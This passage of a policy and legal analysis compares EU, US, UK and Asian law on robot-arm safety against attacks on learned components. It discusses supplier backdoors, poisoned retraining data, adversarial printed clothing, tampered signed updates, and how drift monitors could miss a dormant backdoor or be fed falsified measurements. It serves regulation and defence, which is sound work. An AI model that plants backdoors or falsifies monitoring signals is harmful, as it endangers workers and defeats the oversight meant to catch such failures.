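Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the test is different: a change is substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The European Commission's draft suggests asking whether an update adds new ways into the product, enables new attacks, or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. It gives the example of a dashboard that only displayed data from machines and gains the ability to control them, which is a substantial modification. In another example, switching on automated control in a monitoring system is not a substantial modification, as the manufacturer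 had already assessed that function. Security updates generally don't count as substantial modifications unless they bring new risks or change the product's purpose.

The table applies both tests to possible changes to the packing arm.

| Change | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining with recordings from the usual source | No | No, if the original risk assessment still holds |
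| Retraining with recordings from a new outside contractor | No, if planned | Possibly, because the contractor is a new way in for poisoned data |
| Unplanned feature that accepts spoken instructions over the internet | Only if it makes new protective devices necessary | Probably, because it adds an interface and new attacks |
| Unplanned update that lets the arm handle knives | Probably, because people would need more protection | Probably, if the purpose was to pack boxes |

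If the arm has a type-examination certificate, an update can need additional approval from a notified body even when it isn't a substantial modification, because arms sold after the retraining must match an approved type. The manufacturer could therefore be allowed to install the retrained model on arms already in factories before it can sell new arms with that model.

The final guidance is more lenient than the draft on products sold before 11 December 2027. Under the draft, a substantial modification after that date would have brought the whole product under the Act. According to Orrick, the final version doesn't require the manufacturer to bring the entire product into compliance. That should make it easier to improve older robot arms, although unmodified parts may stay insecure.

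### What the logs would reveal

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires every machine's control system to allow a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and these records must be kept for one year. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the packing arm's fixed camera model needs only the five-year log.

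These logs work best against intruders:

| What happened | Intervention and version log | Decision log | Camera images, if anyone keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the camera model | The replacement and its time, unless the intruder altered the log | "No person" | A person whom the approved model would have found |
| A supplier planted a backdoor | The approved version | "No person" | Perhaps the trigger |
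| Someone wore a printed jacket | The approved version | "No person" | The jacket |
| Someone gave a dangerous instruction | Probably nothing | The camera model's decisions, but not necessarily the instruction | The resulting movement |

A decision log would help establish that the camera model had failed rather than the brakes. But a "no person" entry looks the same whether the cause was a jacket, a backdoor or poor light, so investigators need the image to tell them apart. With it, they can rerun the approved model, cover parts of the picture and see whether hiding a suspect pattern makes the person detectable.

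Keeping every image takes far more storage than keeping every decision. An arm that works 2,000 hours a year and processes thirty images a second makes 216 million decisions a year. At 100 bytes each, the decisions take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. At 100 kilobytes each, the images take up about 22 terabytes. They also show workers all day, which raises questions under data-protection law.

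A manufacturer could keep only the last minute of images and save them permanently when something unusual happens, such as a contact or conflicting readings from the scanner and the camera. This would preserve most of the useful evidence, but if the arm had only a camera, the images of a near miss that nobody noticed would be lost.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, including access or changes to data and functions, "with an opt-out mechanism for the user" (Annex I, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu). Opting out doesn't allow a factory to remove the logs that machinery law requires, so the manufacturer should keep the two logging functions separate.

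### From a tampered model to a repaired arm

Suppose an attacker breaks into the manufacturer's update server in 2028, steals the signing key and sends an altered camera model to 60 robot arms in three countries. The arms accept the model because its signature is valid. A technician investigating a late stop then finds that one arm's model has a different fingerprint from the version the manufacturer built. The times of the manufacturer's actions are illustrative, and the reporting deadlines are calculated from them.

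| Time since discovery | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| First hour | Shuts down the update server and tells all customers with that version to stop their arms |
| Hour 6 | Confirms the tampering, records the time, and informs the machinery authorities in all three countries |
| By hour 30 | Sends the early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Hour 48 | Releases the last clean model, signed with a new key |
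| By hour 78 | Sends the fuller notification |
| Days 3 to 10 | Checks each arm's software and stopping distance with the customer before it restarts |
| By day 16 | Sends the final report on the exploited vulnerability |
| By about day 34 | Sends the final report on the incident |

The theft probably counts as a severe incident, because a recital of the Act lists malicious code in a manufacturer's update channel as an example. If the attacker also exploited a flaw in the arm itself, the manufacturer must meet the deadlines for an exploited vulnerability as well.

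Replacing the signing key can take much longer than two days. Secure start-up relies on a public key that nobody can rewrite, so the arms would reject software signed with a new key. The manufacturer can avoid this by storing a second public key in each arm before sale and keeping the matching secret key offline. Otherwise, technicians may have to replace parts in all 60 arms.

Reinstalling the old model raises a similar problem, because an arm protected against outdated software will reject a lower version number. The manufacturer should therefore reissue the old weights under a higher number. This is a repair and needs no new conformity assessment, because the weights are the ones it originally assessed. But the attack may show that the update process was never adequate. If the manufacturer redesigns that process, it must revise its risk assessment and check whether its certificate needs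 an additional approval.

A backdoor planted by a supplier would take longer to remove because there may be no clean earlier version to restore. The manufacturer would then have to find trustworthy recordings, retrain the model and test it again. In the meantime, an arm with a separate scanner could keep working with its camera model switched off, provided the scanner covers everyone who can come within reach.

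### Fast patches and slow certificates

Security specialists want manufacturers to release fixes within days, whereas safety engineers want evidence that a fix hasn't introduced a new danger. The jacket trial described earlier takes 25 days, not counting retraining or a notified body's review. Releasing the new model sooner might protect workers from the known jacket but make the arm worse at detecting people who crouch.

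#### The case for continuous conformity

*Certifying Ghosts*, a 2026 paper by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches on the Cyber Resilience Act, argues that certification is already too slow to keep up with attacks. It says the Act rests on four assumptions: flaws are hard to find, a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws at sale, attacks are rare enough to notice, and fixes keep pace. AI agents that search for vulnerabilities undermine all four. A product can therefore become easy to attack without changing, and no rule requires it to be reassessed when that happens.

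The paper supports this with data on 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. The median time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Some evidence is more modest, such as a test in which one agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions but 7% without them.

Mayoral-Vilches tested an attacking AI agent on two robots, with and without a defence called the Robot Immune System, which combines a firewall with a defensive AI agent. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the attacker achieved 79% of its objectives without the defence and 14% with it. On a Hookii robotic lawn mower, whose 38 vulnerabilities included a way to override its safety functions and boundary, the rate fell from 75% to 8%. The attacker never gained safety-critical control in the defended runs. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the defence detected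 the attacks within 8 seconds on one robot and 12 on the other, but describes the defender's timings as illustrative.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, the company behind the defence, so he has a commercial interest in a law that requires continuous, AI-operated protection. The attack data don't depend on that interest, but independent researchers need to repeat the robot results. The defensive agent is also another learned component with access to the robot, and the paper acknowledges that attackers could target it.

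The Act requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments up to date and review their tests when new threats appear, so the claim that it takes no account of attackers' growing abilities also goes too far. The paper is right that new attack tools don't by themselves trigger a new conformity assessment. A defender that watches for intrusions would also not stop an attack that uses a printed jacket, a kind of attack on AI products that the paper explicitly leaves aside.

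#### Measuring distance from the certified state

Eide and Holt of Wybe Labs propose a different form of continuous compliance in *ARC-2*. They treat the certified state as a region and measure how far the working machine has moved from it:

distance = the smallest difference between the machine's current state and any state in the certified region

If the manufacturer certified an arm to detect people between 1.5 and 1.8 metres away and it now detects them at 1.6 metres, its distance from the certified range is zero. If it detects them at 1.4 metres, the distance is 0.1 metres. In practice, one number is not enough to describe a robot's state, so Eide and Holt would monitor separate signals for the model, its abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings.

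Small deviations would lead to closer monitoring or a narrower range of permitted tasks. After larger ones, the machine would put down its load if that is safe, then make a controlled stop. It would lose permissions automatically but regain them only after a person had reviewed the evidence. Recovery would start with a person confirming each action, followed by a supervised trial and an audit. If the surroundings have changed rather than the machine, the proposal calls for recertification, because the old tests no longer match the conditions it works in.

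Eide and Holt suggest approving a range of changes in advance, which would also fit the Machinery Regulation's exemption for planned changes. The packing arm's plan might allow retraining with new recordings if the arm still passes a fixed set of stopping tests, but require a new review for any new task or sensor.

Monitoring a system's distance from its certified state would be much less useful against several of the attacks on learned components. A backdoor that was present at certification is part of the certified state, so its distance is zero until the trigger appears. A single jacket may not change the monitored averages at all. Eide and Holt also warn that an attacker could falsify the measurements to hide a change or force needless stops. They haven't validated the method experimentally and don't know which thresholds would work on real robots.

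#### A safe state to fall back on

The manufacturer can avoid much of the conflict by certifying a restricted mode in advance. The packing arm might slow to 0.25 metres per second, or rely on the scanner alone with a larger protective field. When someone reports a new attack, the manufacturer can order that mode within an hour and take the 25 days it needs to test a new model. The factory loses output, but nobody has to choose between a vulnerable model and an untested one. An arm that depends entirely on its camera may have to stop, unless it can run at a speed and force low enough to prevent injury.

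### Who pays when an attacker contributes to an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Directive still governs older products. Under both, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

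The new Directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a company that sells the camera model separately can be liable alongside the arm's manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds an open motion model into its arm remains liable for the arm.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, the product's ability to keep learning and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The last factor applies particularly well to a camera system that detects people. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a software vendor's summary of the Commission's published answers, says that the Act's duties on security updates can also be relevant when a court decides whether a product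 was defective.

An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person if a defect also contributed to the harm. Suppose an intruder replaces the camera model through an unprotected port and the arm breaks a worker's wrist. The worker can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover money from the intruder. If the port had strong protection and the intruder defeated it by extraordinary means, the arm may not have been defective, in which case the manufacturer would owe nothing under the Directive.

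The printed jacket is harder to judge. If a court finds that the arm broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, it must presume that the arm was defective. The compensation claim could therefore depend on the disputed question of whether section 1.2.1 covers the jacket. The manufacturer might argue that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the weakness, but the published clothing experiments make this hard to defend. A worker who knowingly wore the jacket to fool the arm could receive less compensation or none.

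Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was sold. This defence fails if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can update a robot arm remotely but doesn't fix a known weakness therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the arm was safe when sold.

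#### Evidence that may no longer exist

A worker is unlikely to be able to explain why a neural network failed to detect them. Under the Directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

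Logs may be deleted before a claim begins. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, within an overall limit of ten years from the sale (25 for some injuries that appear slowly). Safety-decision data must be kept for at least one year, so a manufacturer could lawfully delete the records in month 13 and receive a claim in month 30.

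The European Union also requires the logs to be kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority requests them. A manufacturer might cite that word to oppose a worker's request for the logs, although the more natural reading is that it limits the purpose of compulsory logging, not a court's power to order disclosure. It is sensible to preserve the logs and images from any accident until the time for claims has passed.

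### What employers and plant operators must do

The Directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, so a factory can't use it to claim for damage to its own machines or for lost production. Whether the factory can recover those losses depends on contracts, insurance and national law. It also has duties as an employer.

EU workplace law requires employers to assess risks, choose suitable equipment and keep it safe throughout its working life. They must also have equipment inspected after exceptional events that could make it dangerous, such as accidents or modifications. A tampered update would reasonably count as such an event, so the factory should take part in the checks before the arm restarts.

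For the packing arm, these general duties mean that the employer should install updates promptly, keep unauthorised people away from the maintenance port, investigate sudden increases in false stops, and preserve the clothing and camera images after an accident. Larger manufacturers in sectors such as machinery and vehicles may also fall under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An attack on one arm could then lead to separate reports from its manufacturer and the factory that uses it.

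A factory that changes the arm can also take on the manufacturer's role. If it removes the scanner and relies on the camera alone, it increases the risk and makes a new protective device necessary. This probably counts as a substantial modification, in which case the factory has to carry out the new conformity assessment itself.

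## What machinery law requires outside the European Union

The main machine-safety laws of the United States, Great Britain, Japan and South Korea don't mention malicious interference, so anyone applying them to an attack has to use rules written for accidents. EU law puts most duties on the manufacturer before sale, whereas American and Japanese law put most on the employer who runs the machine.

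### The employer's duty in the United States

No US federal agency has to approve an industrial robot arm before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standards specific to robotics, according to its robotics page, but its general rules on guarding machines and cutting the power during maintenance also apply to robots.

Where no standard covers a hazard, OSHA can rely on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* describes the clause as a catch-all, since Congress apparently recognised that OSHA couldn't write standards for every type of employer. In an interpretation letter, OSHA (2003) lists what it must prove:

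1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its employees were exposed.
2. The hazard was recognised.
3. The hazard was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

Suppose the arm relies on its camera alone and hits a worker whose printed jacket hid them from the camera model. OSHA would probably have little trouble proving everything except recognition of the hazard, because a heavy arm can cause serious injury and a laser scanner would have been a feasible correction. But under OSHA's field manual, as quoted by the National Law Review, a hazard is recognised if the employer's own industry knows about it, and knowledge in another industry is generally not enough. Most packing companies don't know about adversarial clothing, although machine-learning researchers do.

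The outcome may therefore depend on how OSHA describes the hazard. Every company that uses a robot arm recognises the hazard of being struck by it, but OSHA would probably lose if it described the hazard as clothing that defeats a person detector. The agency might avoid the question by citing its machine-guarding rule instead.

An employer's own records can also show that it knew about a hazard. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* lists company memos, near-miss reports and corrective actions that the employer didn't keep up. A factory that recorded a machine stopping late for someone in a patterned jacket, then did nothing, would find it hard to deny that it knew about the hazard.

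OSHA's manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, treats robot hazards almost entirely as accidents. Its heading "Unauthorized Access" covers people who walk into the robot's space, not intruders on its network. The manual does recommend comparing the checksums of the safety settings with those from the last inspection, which helps against tampering. This could reveal a shortened stopping distance, unless the intruder had forged the checksum. The manual isn't a rule, but OSHA may use it to support a citation, according to *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno.

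Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. OSHA can then fine the employer and require it to correct the hazard. In 2025 the maximum fine for one serious violation was $16,550. OSHA can't order the manufacturer to recall the same model of arm from other factories.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

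The main American robot standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body, published the first two parts in September 2025. According to A3 (2025), they adopt ISO 10218 as a national standard and include guidance on cybersecurity. A third part, for companies that use robot cells, followed in January 2026 (Robotics 24/7, *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, 2026).

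No federal law requires a manufacturer to follow R15.06. Maren Roush, A3's standards manager for robotics, said in an interview (Mehta, 2025, *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*) that the standard can also be used for AI-driven robots because it requires a risk assessment. She is right, but the assessment covers only the attacks that the person writing it anticipates.

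Much of the standard's force comes from contracts. According to OSHA's manual, employers typically write R15.06 into their contract with the company that installs the robot, then verify compliance when they accept the installation. A buyer could also require in that contract that the arm stop for a dummy in adversarial clothing. A small factory buying one arm may lack the knowledge or bargaining power to ask for this.

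OSHA can't enforce a voluntary standard, but it can cite one as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. The cybersecurity guidance in R15.06 should therefore make it easier to show that robot users knew about network tampering. It would probably help less with a printed jacket, which involves no intrusion.

Insurers can add pressure by charging more or refusing cover when a company can't show that it followed the standard. But they set prices largely from past losses, and there are no documented injuries from attacks on learned components.

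Lawsuits put the strongest pressure on manufacturers. Workers' compensation normally prevents an injured employee from suing the employer, but the employee can usually sue the manufacturer under state law. If the arm did not comply with R15.06, that would be useful evidence that it was defective. Compliance would help the manufacturer's defense but would not guarantee that it wins.

A 1932 case shows why. An appeals court found two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, unseaworthy after they lost their barges in a storm, because neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few other tugs carried one, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A court could reason similarly about an arm without a laser scanner, even if the standard permitted the design.

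Such a claim is harder to win when an attack caused the injury. In many states, a third party's deliberate crime can relieve the manufacturer of liability unless the manufacturer should have foreseen it. Only after someone has been hurt, therefore, may a jury have to decide whether the attack was foreseeable.

### American guidance on AI in industrial control systems

Ludvigsen notes in *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (2025) that the United States has no general cybersecurity law comparable to the EU's. But it has guidance that deals with learned components more directly than the draft European standard on corruption does. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners in six other countries, including the United Kingdom. The document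 tells operators of critical infrastructure to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models.

CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. The camera model isn't a language model, but the motion model is closely related to one, so the advice supports keeping the motion model out of the arm's safety functions.

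Other recommendations suit a packing arm less well. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Someone could approve each new task for the arm, but not movements it plans several times a second. Operators could more easily follow the advice to fall back on conventional automation when a model performs badly.

The guidance also suggests contract terms. A supplier should explain where its models come from and disclose any sign that the AI could take inappropriate action, which would include a known failure to detect people in certain clothing. The guidance is voluntary, but OSHA might cite it as evidence that an industry knew about these attacks. That evidence would be more convincing against a water company than against a packing warehouse.

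### Consumer robots and the ban on foreign-made models

Home robots fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The commission can write mandatory rules, but in most cases it must defer to voluntary standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. It was slow to treat security as part of safety. When it asked for comments on connected products, it excluded data security, and Federal Trade Commission staff responded that poor security could create physical hazards. The CPSC's *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things*, from fiscal year 2019, describes staff as still working out how security and safety relate.

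The commission can also act against a "substantial product hazard" after sale, including by ordering a recall. It could arguably use this power against a home robot that outsiders can take over, even without a cybersecurity rule.

One binding American measure does address security before sale. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC (2026) defines these as mobile robots, including humanoid and four-legged ones. New models on the list can't obtain the authorisation they need for import or sale. The government's reasons included hacking and supply-chain risks, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

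The FCC ban depends on where a robot was made, regardless of how well it resists attack. It excludes a new humanoid built in China even if its security is excellent, but doesn't affect an American one with an unprotected update port. Paganini (2026) reports in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* that already authorised models can stay on sale and receive security updates until 2029. The packing arm is outside the ban because it doesn't move around, and Humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models* lists industrial arms among the exemptions.

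### United Kingdom

Great Britain's Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 put the EU's 2006 Directive into British law. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but they may need an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, to assess products on a list of more dangerous ones. The list includes separately sold devices that detect people but has no entry for machine learning.

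Great Britain's 2008 regulations, like the Directive, set requirements for control systems without mentioning attackers, so the old disagreement over whether the Directive covered sabotage still matters there.

British workplace law applies to manufacturers. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment for use at work to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe. The Health and Safety Executive can act against the supplier and the factory. It could argue that signing software updates is a reasonably practicable precaution, although the Act doesn't mention software.

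The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new product rules, but doesn't itself require protection against corruption. Ministers can also use it to treat a product that meets a specified EU law as meeting British requirements. If they did this for the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer could sell the same robot arm in Munich and Leeds after one assessment. But if they kept the British rules as an alternative, another manufacturer could still sell an arm in Britain that was designed to the older requirements.

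Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade in goods, including laws that replace the ones originally listed. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer must therefore protect a robot arm sold in Belfast against corruption, while the 2008 regulations contain no such express duty for one sold in Leeds. The AI requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation should also apply in Northern Ireland, unless the UK uses its limited right to block changes.

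### South Korea, Japan and China

Of these three countries, South Korea has the pre-sale procedure for robots that is most like the EU's. Its Occupational Safety and Health Act requires makers and importers of industrial robots to confirm that the robots meet official safety standards and to file a declaration. Employers must have robots inspected periodically. They must also put up a fence at least 1.8 metres high where a robot could hit someone, unless the installation meets recognised standards.

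These Korean provisions don't mention attackers, but a fence protects people from a hijacked arm as well as from a faulty one. A factory that uses the exception and relies on a camera instead loses that protection.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices and transport. A model that helps run a railway could therefore be covered. The Act doesn't list factory machinery, so the packing arm's camera model is outside the statutory list, though the government can add areas by decree.

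Japan puts most of the responsibility for robot safety on employers. Employers must use a fence or an equivalent measure where an industrial robot could endanger a worker. Since 2013, the government has accepted robots without fences if a risk assessment shows that the danger has been removed. The law requires manufacturers only to "endeavour" to help prevent accidents. Japan's 2025 law on AI sets national policy and contains no penalties.

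China prohibits the sale of products that fail mandatory national standards and requires certification for products in a state catalogue. Its explicit security duties come mainly from cybersecurity law. Under rules from 2021, a maker of network products must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. If a researcher finds a flaw in a connected robot arm's update software, the manufacturer may have to report it in China within that deadline, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a report only once someone has actively exploited the flaw.

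China's Work Safety Law also forbids companies from falsifying data from equipment that monitors safety. This rule is aimed at the company running the plant rather than at an outside attacker, but it treats false data as a safety matter.

### The regimes compared

| Place | Assessment before sale | Malicious interference in binding law | Learned components in binding law | Who can act after an incident |
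|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for the packing arm; the FCC bars new foreign-made mobile robots | Not in workplace-safety law; security risk is the basis of the FCC ban | Not in workplace-safety law | OSHA against the employer; the CPSC for consumer products; courts |
| Great Britain | Usually by the manufacturer; an approved body for some listed products | Not in the 2008 regulations | Not in the 2008 regulations | Health and Safety Executive; courts |
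| Northern Ireland | As in the EU | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2027 | UK authorities applying EU rules; courts |
| South Korea | The manufacturer or importer files a declaration | Not in the robot provisions | AI Basic Act, but its list doesn't name factory machinery | Labour ministry; courts |
| Japan | None specific to industrial robots | Not in the robot provisions | A general AI law without penalties | Labour inspectors; courts |
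| China | Certification for products in a state catalogue | Yes, in cybersecurity law | A general policy clause on AI | Safety, market and cybersecurity authorities; courts |

### The same arm in Munich and Ohio

Suppose a manufacturer sells two identical robot arms in January 2028, one to a factory in Munich and one to a factory in Ohio. Both rely on a camera alone to detect people. Somebody uses a jacket with a printed pattern to hide a worker from the camera, and the arm breaks the worker's wrist.

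| Stage | Munich | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The manufacturer must consider malicious attempts and document its reasoning | No federal duty to consider them; the buyer's contract may require R15.06 |
| Installation | The factory receives a machine with a declaration of conformity | The installer and employer assess the risks and decide whether to add a scanner |
| After the injury | Authorities can demand the technical file and require changes to every arm of that model in the EU | OSHA can investigate the employer and require changes at that factory |
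| Compensation | The worker must prove a defect, and the attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the claim | The worker receives workers' compensation and may sue the manufacturer, which can argue that the crime was unforeseeable |

In Munich, the manufacturer has to decide before sale whether the camera is enough, and that decision covers every arm of that model. In Ohio, each factory may decide for itself, so one could add a laser scanner while another with the same arm and the same risk relies on the camera.

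The difference may shrink in practice because manufacturers prefer to build one version. Roush makes this point about shared standards, which let a company design a single robot for customers worldwide. A manufacturer that adds a scanner to satisfy EU law may therefore include it in Ohio too, though it could instead sell the scanner there as an optional extra.

### Rules before sale or standards with liability

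The best argument for binding rules that apply before sale is that a buyer can't easily see how well a robot arm resists attack. Ludvigsen notes that neglecting security makes a product cheaper to develop, so a careful company can lose business to a careless one. Waiting for accidents is also risky when one tampered update can reach every robot arm of the same model. A liability claim may come too late, and the manufacturer may be abroad or unable to pay.

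Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory safety tests and certification before companies deploy AI-driven robots. They consider voluntary standards useful for technical guidance, but call the lack of laws requiring evaluations a critical gap. They also think it unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories to evaluate such robots, so compulsory certification would need new expertise to be useful.

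Supporters of standards and liability can point to an American rule on mechanical presses. In 1988 OSHA allowed a light curtain to start a press automatically once the worker's hands were clear, if an independent organisation validated the system. No organisation offered to do the validation, and in a 2004 review OSHA found that nobody was using the method. The validation requirement had kept a potentially useful technology out of factories without anyone establishing whether it was dangerous. Compulsory testing of person detectors could have the same result if nobody agrees on what counts as a pass.

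Liability can also adapt without new legislation, because a court can consider whatever precautions were available when the manufacturer sold the arm. Standards can be slow to adapt. The latest revision of R15.06 took seven years, and attacks on learned components changed a great deal in that time.

The case for binding rules is strongest for attacks through a connection, because regulators have little reason to wait for an injury before requiring signed updates and protected settings. For attacks that use printed jackets, a rule requiring an independent way to stop or limit the arm would be easier to enforce than one requiring a reliable camera, but it would also rule out some camera-only designs that might be safe enough.
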